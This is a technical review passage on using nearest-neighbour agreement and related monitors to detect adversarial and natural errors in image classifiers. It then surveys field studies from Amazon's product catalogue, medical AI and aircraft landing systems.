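Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, looked for neighbours at every layer of the classifier. An altered image starts out close to images of its true class, because its pixels have hardly changed. If the classifier mislabels it, it must have moved close to images of another class at some layer. The labels of its neighbours should therefore differ between the early and late layers.

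The method, DkNN for short, needs the classifier, its labelled training set and a separate labelled calibration set. It works as follows:

1. Run every training image through the network and store the output of each layer.
2. Do the same for the new image *x*, and find the *k* training images with the most similar output at each layer.
3. For each class *j*, count the neighbours at all layers whose true label is not *j*. This count is the nonconformity α(*x*, *j*).
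4. Compute the same count for every calibration image, using its true class.
5. For each class *j*, find the share of calibration images whose count is at least α(*x*, *j*), and call it *p*ⱼ(*x*).
6. Predict the class with the largest *p*ⱼ(*x*). That largest value is the credibility of the prediction.

This example uses a three-layer network, *k* = 75 and 750 calibration images. The table shows the neighbours of an altered photograph of a vervet monkey.

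| Label of neighbours | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total | Nonconformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vervet monkey | 60 | 40 | 5 | 105 | 120 |
| Baboon | 15 | 35 | 70 | 120 | 105 |

Suppose 15 of the 750 calibration images have a count of 105 or more, and 9 have a count of 120 or more. Then *p* is 15/750, or 2%, for "baboon" and 9/750, or 1.2%, for "vervet monkey". DkNN therefore predicts "baboon" with a credibility of 2%. This is a strong warning, because only 2% of the calibration images had so little support for their true class.

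DkNN also computes a "confidence", defined as one minus the second-largest *p*, and here it is 98.8%. It is high only because "vervet monkey" has even less support than "baboon", so a reviewer should look at the credibility instead.

The calibration set determines how much disagreement is normal. If early layers mix the classes even for ordinary photographs, 105 disagreeing neighbours out of 225 would be normal. But calibration images from one camera-trap site could set the wrong standard for another.

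Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). They set *k* = 75 and used 750 or 850 calibration images. On clean images, DkNN's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the network's.

They then used three standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image in one step, the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) searches for a very small alteration that changes the label. The table shows accuracy on the attacked images.

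| Dataset | Attack | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| Digits | BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| Digits | C&W | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| House numbers | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| House numbers | BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| House numbers | C&W | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| Traffic signs | BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs | C&W | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN recovered the true class of most C&W images. Fewer of their neighbours had the wrong label than under the other attacks, so the true class could still be the most common label among them. DkNN misclassified more than 80% of BIM images.

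On the traffic signs, most attacked images had a credibility below 0.5, whereas the network's softmax confidence in the wrong class was often above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. But clean images also had credibilities across the whole range, especially the house numbers, so flagging every prediction with a credibility below 0.5 would also have flagged many correct ones. The experiments show that credibility falls under attack, but the results don't include an AUROC or a false-alarm rate.

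Credibility was also low for unfamiliar images. When a network trained on digits was shown letters, its softmax confidence averaged 33% and its credibility averaged 6%. This is a result about out-of-distribution detection, because the network can only answer with a digit and would be wrong about every letter.

Papernot and McDaniel tried an adaptive attack that often succeeded on house numbers and less often on digits. The altered images that succeeded tended to look ambiguous to people too.

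### One score for natural and adversarial errors

A detector that catches attacks won't necessarily catch ordinary mistakes. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, used one score for both, which makes a direct comparison possible. They ran the classifier on an image and on its mirror image, then measured how much the softmax probabilities changed. If the probabilities are *p* for the original and *q* for the mirror image, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

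*D* = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ)

Suppose the classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for baboon, vervet monkey and impala. If it gives the mirror image 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, *D* is 0.001. If it gives the mirror image 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, *D* is 0.37, and the prediction looks suspicious. The only "neighbour" here is an altered copy of the input, so the score needs no reference pool and doesn't test the cluster assumption.

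The table shows AUROCs for the mirror score and softmax confidence. "Top five" means a prediction counts as an error only if the true class is not among the classifier's five best guesses. The attack is C&W, aimed at any wrong class.

| Errors | Softmax confidence | Mirror score |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, STL-10 | 0.806 | 0.814 |
| Natural, CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.835 |
| Natural, ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.852 |
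| Natural, ImageNet (top five) | 0.806 | 0.823 |
| Adversarial, ImageNet (top five) | not listed | 0.966 |

For the same classifier, the score detected adversarial errors with an AUROC of 0.966 and natural errors with an AUROC of 0.823. It also separated most adversarial errors from natural ones, so a threshold high enough to pick out the adversarial images would miss most natural errors. A likely reason is that mirroring an image disrupts an adversarial alteration, whereas a naturally difficult image, such as one of a vervet monkey too close to the camera, is just as hard to recognise when mirrored.

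The mirror score beat softmax confidence by at most 0.017 on natural errors, but its advantage could be much larger under attack. When the attack made the classifier more confident in the wrong class, the AUROC of softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.5 or lower, as it did in Kalita and Singh's experiment, while the mirror score still worked well.

Bahat and colleagues detected natural errors better by training a small network on the classifier's raw scores for the image and several altered copies. Its AUROC was 0.875 on ImageNet and 0.864 on CIFAR-100, but it had to learn from labelled examples of the classifier's mistakes. They considered using the mirror score first to remove attacked images and then the trained network to find natural errors. They warned that this could let an attacker make the trained network reject correct predictions.

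They also tried adaptive attacks, which got past the detector but, in its most resistant version, often needed changes that a person could see.

### Training a detector on neighbourhoods

*Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the neighbour vote with a trained network. The method, LNG, uses the classifier's last hidden layer as its embedding. Its reference pool contains clean images and attacked versions of them. For each new image, LNG collects the five nearest neighbours and their nearest neighbours, then links the ones that are close together. A graph neural network, which processes points along with the links between them, then classifies the new image as adversarial or not.

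LNG learns what the surroundings of an attacked image look like, so it needs examples of attacks in advance. It doesn't use the neighbours' class labels. Abusnaina and colleagues discarded every test image the classifier had misclassified before the attack, so their experiments contain no natural errors. They measure only how well LNG distinguishes attacked images from correctly classified ones.

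Experiments compared LNG with DkNN and with a simpler method that uses neighbours only in the classifier's last hidden layer. On ImageNet, the simpler method had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.57 under four attacks. This is close to chance, as one would expect if the attacks move images close to examples of the class that the classifier wrongly predicts.

LNG did far better, but much of its advantage depended on training on the same attack it was tested against. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC against projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps as BIM does, was 0.91 after training on PGD and only 0.63 after training on C&W. Removing the attacked images from the reference pool lowered the 0.91 to 0.86. The links between neighbours helped most against C&W on ImageNet, where removing them lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.77.

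Abusnaina and colleagues tried one adaptive attack and found that LNG still detected most of the altered images. However, the paper introducing BEYOND, a later detector, reports that adaptive attacks can bypass both LNG and DkNN.

### Altered copies as neighbours

*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents BEYOND, a method that also uses neighbours, but here they are 50 copies of the input image altered by flipping, cropping, recolouring or greying. A separate network that learned its features without labels embeds the image and its copies, and a small classifier on top of that network labels the copies.

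BEYOND then counts the copies whose label matches the prediction of the classifier under test, and the copies whose embedding is close to that of the original image. It flags the image if either count is too low. The thresholds are set using only clean images and allow 5% of them to be flagged by mistake.

The first count resembles a neighbour vote in a second embedding. However, BEYOND gets no information from other photographs of vervet monkeys in the collection, because every vote comes from the same photograph. It doesn't need a reference pool, but training the small classifier requires labelled images, and the second network has to process 51 images for every input.

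He and colleagues give a geometric argument for the closeness count. Suppose an attack moves an image by a distance *a* in the second embedding, but moves a cropped or recoloured copy by a smaller distance *b*. If the two were almost in the same place before the attack, they end up at least about *a* − *b* apart. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 4, the gap is at least about 6 units, while a clean image and its copy might be 1 unit apart. The argument assumes that cropping or recolouring weakens the attack, and that the attack moves the image noticeably in the second embedding.

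The closeness count works best if the attacked image moves away from its copies. This is almost the opposite of what helps a neighbour vote in a second embedding, which works best if the image stays where it was. BEYOND uses both, so it can benefit in either case.

The table compares AUROCs. He and colleagues took the figures for LNG from the LNG paper and ran the other methods themselves. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks.

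| Dataset | Attack | DkNN | LNG, trained on this attack | LNG, trained on C&W | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
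| ImageNet | C&W | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

BEYOND was ahead in most rows without training on any attack. Replacing its second network with others trained in different ways changed the results only moderately. On CIFAR-10, the lowest AUROC for any combination of network and attack was 0.89, from a network that learns to assign images to clusters instead of learning directly to match an image with its altered copy.

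DkNN performed close to chance against PGD and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The original experiments used easier datasets and often larger alterations, so the two sets of results don't necessarily contradict each other. But they suggest that looking at every layer is not enough on its own.

He and colleagues tried adaptive attacks too, and BEYOND resisted small alterations much better than large ones.

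### Better features for DkNN

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) keeps DkNN's neighbour search but changes the features. Its method, U-CAN, attaches a small network to each of several layers of the classifier and leaves the classifier's own weights fixed. Each small network learns to gather images of the same class around a common centre and to keep the centres of different classes apart, which makes the cluster assumption more nearly true at each layer. DkNN then searches for neighbours among the new features.

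The paper calls U-CAN unsupervised because it trains without adversarial examples. U-CAN still uses labelled clean images to train the small networks and as the reference pool.

Mizrahi and colleagues tested three classifiers on CIFAR-10, on photographs of 45 kinds of mammal, and on six ImageNet classes. The table shows the average F1 when an attack may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The detector DNR trains an additional classifier at several layers. Feature squeezing compares the predictions for an image before and after simplifying it, for instance by reducing its colours.

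| Attack | DkNN | U-CAN with DkNN | U-CAN with DNR | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| PGD | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| C&W | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| AutoAttack | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The new features raised DkNN's average F1 by 0.04 to 0.06. DNR gained more, which suggests that the features matter at least as much as the neighbour search. But for the mammal photographs and the VGG-16 network, F1 stayed at 0.75 against C&W and fell from 0.72 to 0.70 against AutoAttack.

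These scores are less impressive than they look. If half of the test images are adversarial, flagging every image gives an F1 of 0.67, and many of the DNR results without U-CAN are almost exactly 0.67. Mizrahi and colleagues also picked the threshold with the best F1 for each combination of dataset, classifier and attack. People running a project can't choose a threshold that way if they don't know which of their photographs are adversarial. Mizrahi and colleagues report no adaptive attacks.

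### Using CLIP to look for the alteration itself

An independent embedding can also help detect adversarial images without a neighbour search. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of ten phrases, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". The method, A⁴D, uses 200 clean images to learn the direction in which these ten similarities vary most, then scores a new image by its position along that direction. It needs no access to the classifier, not even to its prediction.

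They tested seven attacks on four classifiers, using a small version of ImageNet and a collection of street-surface photographs. The average AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 for three classifiers and 0.85 for the fourth, but results varied widely between attacks. The next table shows results for one classifier, DeiT-Small, alongside a simple estimate of image noise that uses no neural network. DeepFool, like C&W, looks for a small alteration, and Square alters square patches of the image.

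| Attack | A⁴D | Simple noise estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| AutoAttack | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Square | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| C&W | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 0.79 | 0.51 |

For three attacks, A⁴D was only slightly better than measuring the noise. Krakover and colleagues found that the changes made by C&W and DeepFool follow the edges of objects, while the other attacks' changes look more like random noise. CLIP is sensitive to noise, so it responds more strongly to the other attacks.

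The method therefore detects signs of tampering, whether or not the classifier's answer is wrong. It is unlikely to flag a sharp photograph of a vervet monkey that the classifier mistakes for a baboon, but it might well flag a grainy night-time photograph that the classifier got right.

These results also show that an attack on the classifier can shift an image's embedding in a second model, CLIP, even when the alteration is too small to see. A neighbour vote could still work, because the embedding can move towards "noisy" without moving towards "baboon", but Krakover and colleagues didn't compare the image's neighbours before and after the attack.

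Small changes in the wording of the phrases can matter a lot. "An image with noise" works, but "A noisy image" hardly separates clean images from attacked ones under any attack. Krakover and colleagues chose the phrases by hand, based on their performance on validation images, so a project with very different images might need attacked examples to choose its own phrases. The researchers report no tests against adaptive attacks.

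### How many neighbours a robust vote needs

The attacks so far have targeted the deployed classifier. The neighbour vote is also a classifier, and Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, worked out when small changes to an input can change the vote. They define the robustness radius of a classifier *f* at an input *x* as the distance from *x* to the closest input that *f* labels differently. An attacker who moves *x* by less than this distance can't change its label.

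Their results cover two classes and Euclidean distance. As before, η(*x*) is the probability that an input at *x* belongs to class 1. Suppose that η(*x*) is strictly between 0 and 1 and varies smoothly near *x*, and that the inputs have a continuous density. If *k* stays fixed while the number of labelled examples grows, the robustness radius at *x* shrinks to zero.

More data makes the vote less robust. Suppose that 90% of the examples near *x* have the label "baboon" and *k* = 5. The chance that at least three of five random neighbours have another label is about 1 in 117. In a sparse pool, every point near *x* has the same five neighbours, so the vote is probably right for all of these points. As the pool gets denser, the points in even a tiny region around *x* have thousands of different sets of five neighbours. Some of these sets will have the wrong majority, and *x* has to move only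 a very short distance to reach one.

A larger *k* prevents this by averaging over more labels. For *n* examples in *d* dimensions, Wang and colleagues prove that it is enough for *k* to grow at least as fast as

√(*d* × *n* × log *n*)

If the number of neighbours grows fast enough with the pool's size and dimension, the robustness of the vote approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, under suitable continuity conditions. The rule for this growth leaves out constants. If we set them to 1, a pool of 100,000 photographs needs about 3,400 neighbours in ten dimensions and about 24,000 in 512 dimensions. The checks in this field typically use between 5 and 200. A vote among 3,400 neighbours could never support a species that appears in only 50 photographs.

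Wang and colleagues agree that such values of *k* are too high for practical use, and leave open whether a smaller *k* would be enough. The problem also disappears in regions where every example has the same label. They therefore propose removing training examples that lie too close to examples of the other class, then using a single nearest neighbour. The method keeps examples whose labels, and whose neighbours' labels, can be confirmed with high confidence.

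Clean regions are less likely in an unlabelled pool, because the classifier's scattered mistakes act like wrong labels even where the true classes don't mix. The theorem also protects against an attacker only if the attacker's changes are limited under the distance it uses. A tiny change in the pixels can move an image far in an embedding, so a robustness radius in the embedding doesn't by itself protect against small changes to the photograph.

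### What abstaining adds

In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) allowed the attacker to move an embedding any distance, but only in a random direction or, more generally, within a random subspace.

They first proved that any classifier that always gives an answer does badly in this setting. With two or more classes, at least one fills no more than half of an enormous ball drawn around all the data. For nearly every input of that class, a random direction gives the attacker a chance of nearly 50% or more of reaching a region with a different label. This holds however well the real data are clustered, because the attacker can use the empty space around them.

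Abstaining makes that empty space useless. Balcan and colleagues give an input the label of its nearest training example only if that example is within a distance τ, and otherwise answer "don't know". To cause a wrong answer, the attacker has to land within τ of a training example from another class. If such an example is at a distance *r*, a random line comes close enough with a probability of roughly

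(τ / *r*)ⁿ⁻¹

where *n* is the number of dimensions and constants are left aside. With τ = *r*/10, this is 1% in three dimensions and 10⁻²⁰ in 21 dimensions. For 50,000 training examples, the bound on the total risk is 50,000 times as large, which is useless in three dimensions and still tiny in 21.

The guarantee requires τ to be much smaller than the distance to other classes, but if τ is too small, the method will also abstain on ordinary inputs. Such abstentions are rare only if the data satisfies a strong form of the cluster assumption, in which most points lie in a limited number of small balls, each with plenty of labelled training examples.

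The experiments on CIFAR-10 used embeddings of 512 numbers and attacks along one random direction. A standard linear classifier trained on these embeddings was wrong on 5.6% of clean images, and the attack succeeded on every image. The method with abstention was wrong on 4.1% of clean images and 4.8% of attacked ones, and it abstained on 3.3% of clean images. With an embedding trained without class labels, one setting had an error of 1.2% under attack but abstained on 33% of clean images. Both versions used labelled training examples as neighbours, after removing those that were too close to another class.

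Balcan and colleagues' result is a reason for a neighbour check to measure distance as well as agreement. A limit on the distance to the neighbours would flag an image far from everything in the pool, even if agreement were perfect. But the theorem offers no protection against attackers who choose their direction, as real attackers can.

### Why detection is almost as hard as classification

Tramèr showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that, in one important sense, noticing an attack is not much easier than classifying the attacked image correctly.

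Suppose a classifier with a detector handles every alteration up to a size ε. For a clean image, it gives the right label and raises no flag. For any altered version within ε, it either gives the right label or raises a flag. One can then build a classifier that never abstains and gives the right label for every alteration up to ε/2:

1. Take the possibly altered image *x*′.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of *x*′ for one that the detector does not flag.
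3. Return the label of that image.

The search always finds an unflagged image, because the original clean image is within ε/2 of *x*′ and the detector doesn't flag it. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of *x*′, so it is within ε of the original. Since the detector hasn't flagged it, its label is right. If the detector sometimes fails, the new classifier's error rate is no higher than the detector's combined failure rate.

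The new classifier would usually be far too slow to use, because step 2 may have to search an enormous number of images. So the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient detector, or imply that building one is as much work as building a robust classifier. In practice, it helps check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. If a detector resists all alterations of up to 8 steps per pixel value, then a classifier that resists all alterations of up to 4 steps exists in principle. Tramèr applied this reasoning to published detectors and found that most of their claims implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built.

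The theorem requires the detector to withstand every alteration within the limit, so a high AUROC against a fixed list of attacks is not enough for it to apply. Despite the scores reported above, U-CAN and the CLIP-based detector could therefore still fail against an attacker who knows how they work.

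## Evidence from deployed systems and field data

Very little of the evidence from deployed systems concerns neighbour agreement. The main exception is *NNCR* (Kuo, Chu and colleagues, 2023), which used nearest neighbours to look for wrong and missing product classifications at Amazon. The other field studies assess whole groups of predictions or use monitors that don't compare neighbours' labels, but they are still useful because a neighbour check would have many of the same practical problems.

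### Neighbours in Amazon's product catalogue

A product can belong to many classes, so the catalogue stores a separate true-or-false answer for each one. A box of pencils might have "true" for stationery and "false" for food. Models supply most of the answers, and human annotators have supplied some, but only for a few classes per product.

NNCR represents each product's title as a vector of 128 numbers, a weighted average of the vectors for its words. It finds the *k* nearest products with human labels and ignores any beyond a fixed distance. For each class, if the neighbours' human answers all agree, NNCR adopts that answer, and if they conflict, it makes no prediction. When the adopted answer differs from the catalogue's, NNCR issues a revision signal, provided that the neighbours are numerous or close enough to reach a minimum score.

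This is a neighbour check with a labelled pool and a very strict vote. Suppose each human answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Three answers will conflict about 14% of the time, but all three will be wrong only once in 8,000 cases. If only one neighbour has an answer for the class, no other answer can contradict it, and the 5% error rate remains. The paper's illustration includes a prediction based on a single neighbour.

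The distance limit is fairly generous. At a distance of 0.2, a green scooter has the same scooter in black as a neighbour. At 1.0, the largest distance allowed, a plush American football player has a plush baseball mascot as a neighbour. That is close enough to check the class "toy", but perhaps not to check a class for a particular sport.

Kuo and colleagues first tested NNCR on 114 million labelled products in about 73,000 classes. They hid the labels of 30% of the products, predicted them from the rest, and compared the results with those of locality-sensitive hashing, the approximate search method, in the same embedding. With *k* = 15, NNCR's precision was 1.1 percentage points higher and its recall 21.6 points higher. With *k* = 150, the gains were 2.0 and 16.0 points, since a longer list of neighbours is less likely to be unanimous. The paper gives only these differences, so a gain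 of 1.1 points could mean a rise from 60% to 61.1% or from 97% to 98.1%.

They then ran NNCR on newly arrived products. It issued 13.6 million revision signals with *k* = 15 and 16.0 million with *k* = 30, compared with 5.1 million for the approximate search. About 34% of NNCR's signals (4.6 million with *k* = 15) were new, meaning that an existing ensemble of several algorithms and kinds of data had not produced them.

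Kuo and colleagues report no human review of these signals, so the share of correct revisions is unknown. Their abstract calls a significant number of the unique revisions correct, but the new products had no labels to confirm this. If 90% of the 4.6 million signals were right, NNCR found about 4.2 million problems that the ensemble missed. If 10% were right, it found 460,000, along with 4.2 million false alarms. Some signals also fill gaps instead of correcting errors. In one example, the catalogue doesn't record whether a product is a phone, and NNCR proposes "true".

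### Adding human judges

A second Amazon system did use human judges. Jiang, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Proactive and Automatic Detection of Product Misclassifications at Massive Scale*, start with five lightweight methods for finding suspicious classifications. One looks for differing classifications within a product family, such as the same shirt in several sizes. Another finds similar products using embeddings of their names and images, which the classifiers often can't use because they must run in real time. The other three use relationships between products and classification tasks, or between tasks.

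A more compute-intensive model, trained on human-labelled examples of misclassified products, then identifies which candidates are real errors. For each classification task, people label a sample of the errors it identifies. If precision reaches a threshold such as 95%, the system corrects that task's errors automatically. Otherwise, the new labels are used to retrain the model, and the process repeats.

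If people label 100 cases and find 95 real errors, the 95% confidence interval for precision is roughly 89% to 98%. A task with a true precision of 90% would have about a 6% chance of passing in each round, so repeated rounds give it several chances to pass by luck.

Jiang, Chu and colleagues report that the system cost less than 10% as much as the original classification. They estimate that people would have needed 14.6 years to review and correct the same errors. They don't report how many errors it missed or how many candidates came from each of the five sources, so we can't tell how well similar products worked as a source compared with the other four.

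### Judging groups of patients

SUDO, a method for checking medical AI without labels for the new patients, gives its verdict on a group of predictions. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *SUDO*, first sort the predictions by the probability that the model gave. Suppose the model estimates the chance that a skin lesion is malignant. To judge the predictions between 0.6 and 0.7, SUDO works as follows:

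1. Take a sample of the images in that interval and temporarily label them all "malignant".
2. Train a small classifier to distinguish them from an equal number of images with a known label of "benign".
3. Test this classifier on other images with known labels.
4. Repeat the process with the temporary label "benign" and known malignant images.
5. Subtract one classifier's performance from the other's.

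If nearly all the sampled lesions are malignant, the first classifier learns the right distinction and does well. The second has to separate malignant lesions from other malignant lesions, so it does badly. If the sample is an even mixture, the difference between their performance is close to zero, so a small difference indicates that the whole interval is unreliable.

Kiyasseh and colleagues tested SUDO on two skin-lesion models whose AUROCs for detecting malignancy had fallen to 0.56 and 0.67 on 656 images from Stanford. Across ten probability intervals, SUDO's score correlated with the true share of malignant lesions at −0.84 for one model and −0.76 for the other. The sign depends only on the order of subtraction used to compute the score. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten intervals, and an observed correlation of 0.76 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about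 0.25 to 0.94. On 85,054 tissue images from a hospital that the model had not seen in training, the correlation was −0.79.

Researchers also applied SUDO to a model that reads cancer patients' notes and estimates how well they can carry out daily activities. The new notes had no labels, so the researchers used survival as an indirect test. Among patients whose predictions were reliable according to SUDO, median survival was 1.87 years in the healthier group and 0.68 years in the less healthy group. This difference supports the grouping, but it can't show that any particular patient was in the right group.

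SUDO flagged the predictions for another 3,729 patients, about 22% of the total, as unreliable. To find the errors among them, a hospital would have to read all 3,729 patients' notes. SUDO would also miss a confident mistake in an interval where nearly every other prediction is right. Kiyasseh and colleagues acknowledge that SUDO can't assess individual predictions, since it needs enough cases to train a classifier.

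The method also needs accurately labelled data from elsewhere. In a simulation, randomly flipping half of the labels used for testing lowered the correlation from 0.99 to 0.33. Large changes in how the two classes were distributed also disrupted it.

### Alarms about a batch

D3M, the monitor from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, produces one result for each batch of inputs. It requires a last layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set. D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from that range and measures how often each set disagrees with the model's normal predictions. It then compares the highest disagreement rate with the highest rates for batches of familiar data.

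Suppose the highest disagreement rate in familiar batches of 50 patients rarely exceeds 14%, or seven patients. If one set of alternative predictions disagrees with the model on 12 patients in a new batch, D3M raises an alarm.

The alarm doesn't mean those 12 predictions are wrong. Another set of alternatives might disagree on a different 12 patients, and D3M picks the alternative classes partly at random to make the sets more varied. The model may also be wrong about patients for whom every set agrees with it. All the sets use the same embedding, so if the embedding confuses two conditions, the alternatives may repeat the mistake.

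The table shows how often D3M detected a known decline in accuracy, with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of images made to resemble CIFAR-10.

| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 images | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images, another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

D3M's heart-disease results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50 inputs. Detectron, which needs the original training data during monitoring, detected 82% of the declines on that dataset with 50 inputs. D3M's advantage is that a hospital doesn't have to keep sensitive training records on the monitoring system.

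The researchers also tested D3M on models that use real hospital records to predict whether patients will die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 performed about as well on later ones, and D3M raised few alarms. This matters because many drift detectors raise an alarm whenever the patients change, even if the predictions are still good. Another model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 got worse as the share of older patients rose, and D3M and the other methods all detected the decline.

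Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, a hospital that checked one batch a week would expect two or three false alarms a year. Each one could lead to an investigation of the whole batch.

### Monitors for an aircraft landing

Monitors can also assess single images. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a system that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the system's design limits. The second checks whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges is unusual. The third compares values inside the neural network with those from correct detections in training. None of them checks agreement among neighbours, though the third is related because it groups the training values into clusters.

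The task was realistic, but the test images were synthetic, so this was not a field trial. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or located it too inaccurately.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Good predictions rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
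| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The first three columns of percentages are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them. Dario and colleagues call the share of accepted errors the residual hazard. Using all three monitors cut it by almost half, from 20.2% to 10.5%, but the monitors also rejected images in which the network had located the runway correctly, and these made up 31.1% of all images.

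Much of the reduction came from the sheer number of rejections, since the monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have lowered the residual hazard to about 12.0%. Among the images that the three monitors accepted, the error rate was still 17.7%. The position and image monitors were hardly better than random rejection, which shows that unusual inputs can be a poor proxy for wrong predictions. The monitor based on network values did better, though five in eight of its rejections were false alarms.

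Dario and colleagues also corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. For several of these corruptions, the image monitor reduced the residual hazard to zero, but only by rejecting essentially every image. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor based on network values caught errors on only 4.7%. A neighbour check in the classifier's own embedding could have the same weakness, because the noise that causes the mistake also changes the embedding.

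The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many good predictions for safety-critical use.

### What people use when labels are missing

Naveed and colleagues' review of 136 works does not list neighbour agreement among the methods for monitoring accuracy. When labels are unavailable, six of the works use some measure of the model's uncertainty, such as its confidence. Eight train another model to predict errors, and one runs a second model for the same task and compares the answers. Many others look for changes in the data, often with statistical tests that compare recent inputs with older ones.

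The absence of neighbour agreement from the review is weaker evidence than it seems, because the review excluded papers that only described a new way to detect drift or unfamiliar inputs. It also excluded work on monitoring large language models and other foundation models.

Only about 13% of the works report an evaluation in industry. Roughly half rely on laboratory experiments or similar tests, and nearly a quarter propose a solution without a formal evaluation. The lack of field evidence is therefore a problem for monitoring in general. Thirteen works mention manual effort as a limitation, usually because engineers must set thresholds and read reports, or experts must label data.

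### Search time and an ageing pool

An exact search of a large pool is slow even on powerful hardware. On machines with eight graphics processors each, NNCR's exact search took 2.6 hours per machine with *k* = 15 and 3.5 hours with *k* = 30, while the approximate search took 1.3 hours.

The faster, approximate search found quite different neighbours from the exact search. When Kuo and colleagues asked for 80 neighbours per product, the approximate search returned only 14% of the pairs that the exact search found. Most of the pairs that only the approximate search found were relatively far apart. A project that switches to a faster search should therefore check that its flags remain similar.

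Merging products with almost identical titles reduced NNCR's search time by about a quarter. Near-copies with human labels are useful, unlike those in a pool of predictions, because the label for a green scooter can help check the classification of the same scooter in black.

A labelled pool goes out of date as new products arrive. Kuo and colleagues also tested NNCR by using older products to classify newer ones, some of which could belong to new classes. However, they report those results only as differences from a baseline with *k* = 40, so readers can't tell how much accuracy drops with an older pool. Updating the index is easy, since NNCR built it in about half a minute, and the main expense is getting people to label the new products.

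Adding unlabelled inputs to the pool would keep it current without that expense, but it can add errors. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a factory inspection system that compares each new image with a stored bank of images. The paper warns that adding new images to the bank without labels is unsafe, because a defective item could be stored as an example of a normal one.

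### New classes

A camera-trap classifier with no class for aardwolves might label all of them "hyena". Because aardwolves look alike, they would form a cluster in an unlabelled pool, and neighbours in it would all share the same wrong label, like input C in the worked example. *NObSP* (2026) describes a similar problem with a labelled pool. When its model was confidently wrong, the nearest examples could all support the wrong class.

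Distance to the nearest neighbours may help when the pool contains no examples of the new class. In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), a bright supernova of a known type was about 0.12 from its nearest neighbours in the embedding, while a fast blue transient, a type absent from training, was about 0.22 from its own. The paper suggests treating the larger distance as a sign of novelty and showing the neighbours to a human expert. Two examples don't show how often the distances for known and new types overlap.

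The warning can also disappear as similar photographs accumulate. The first aardwolf in an unlabelled pool may be far from every other photograph. Once the pool contains a hundred aardwolves, each has close neighbours, and neither distance nor agreement looks suspicious. Measuring distance only to older, labelled photographs avoids this, but it also flags ordinary animals when the season or the camera changes.

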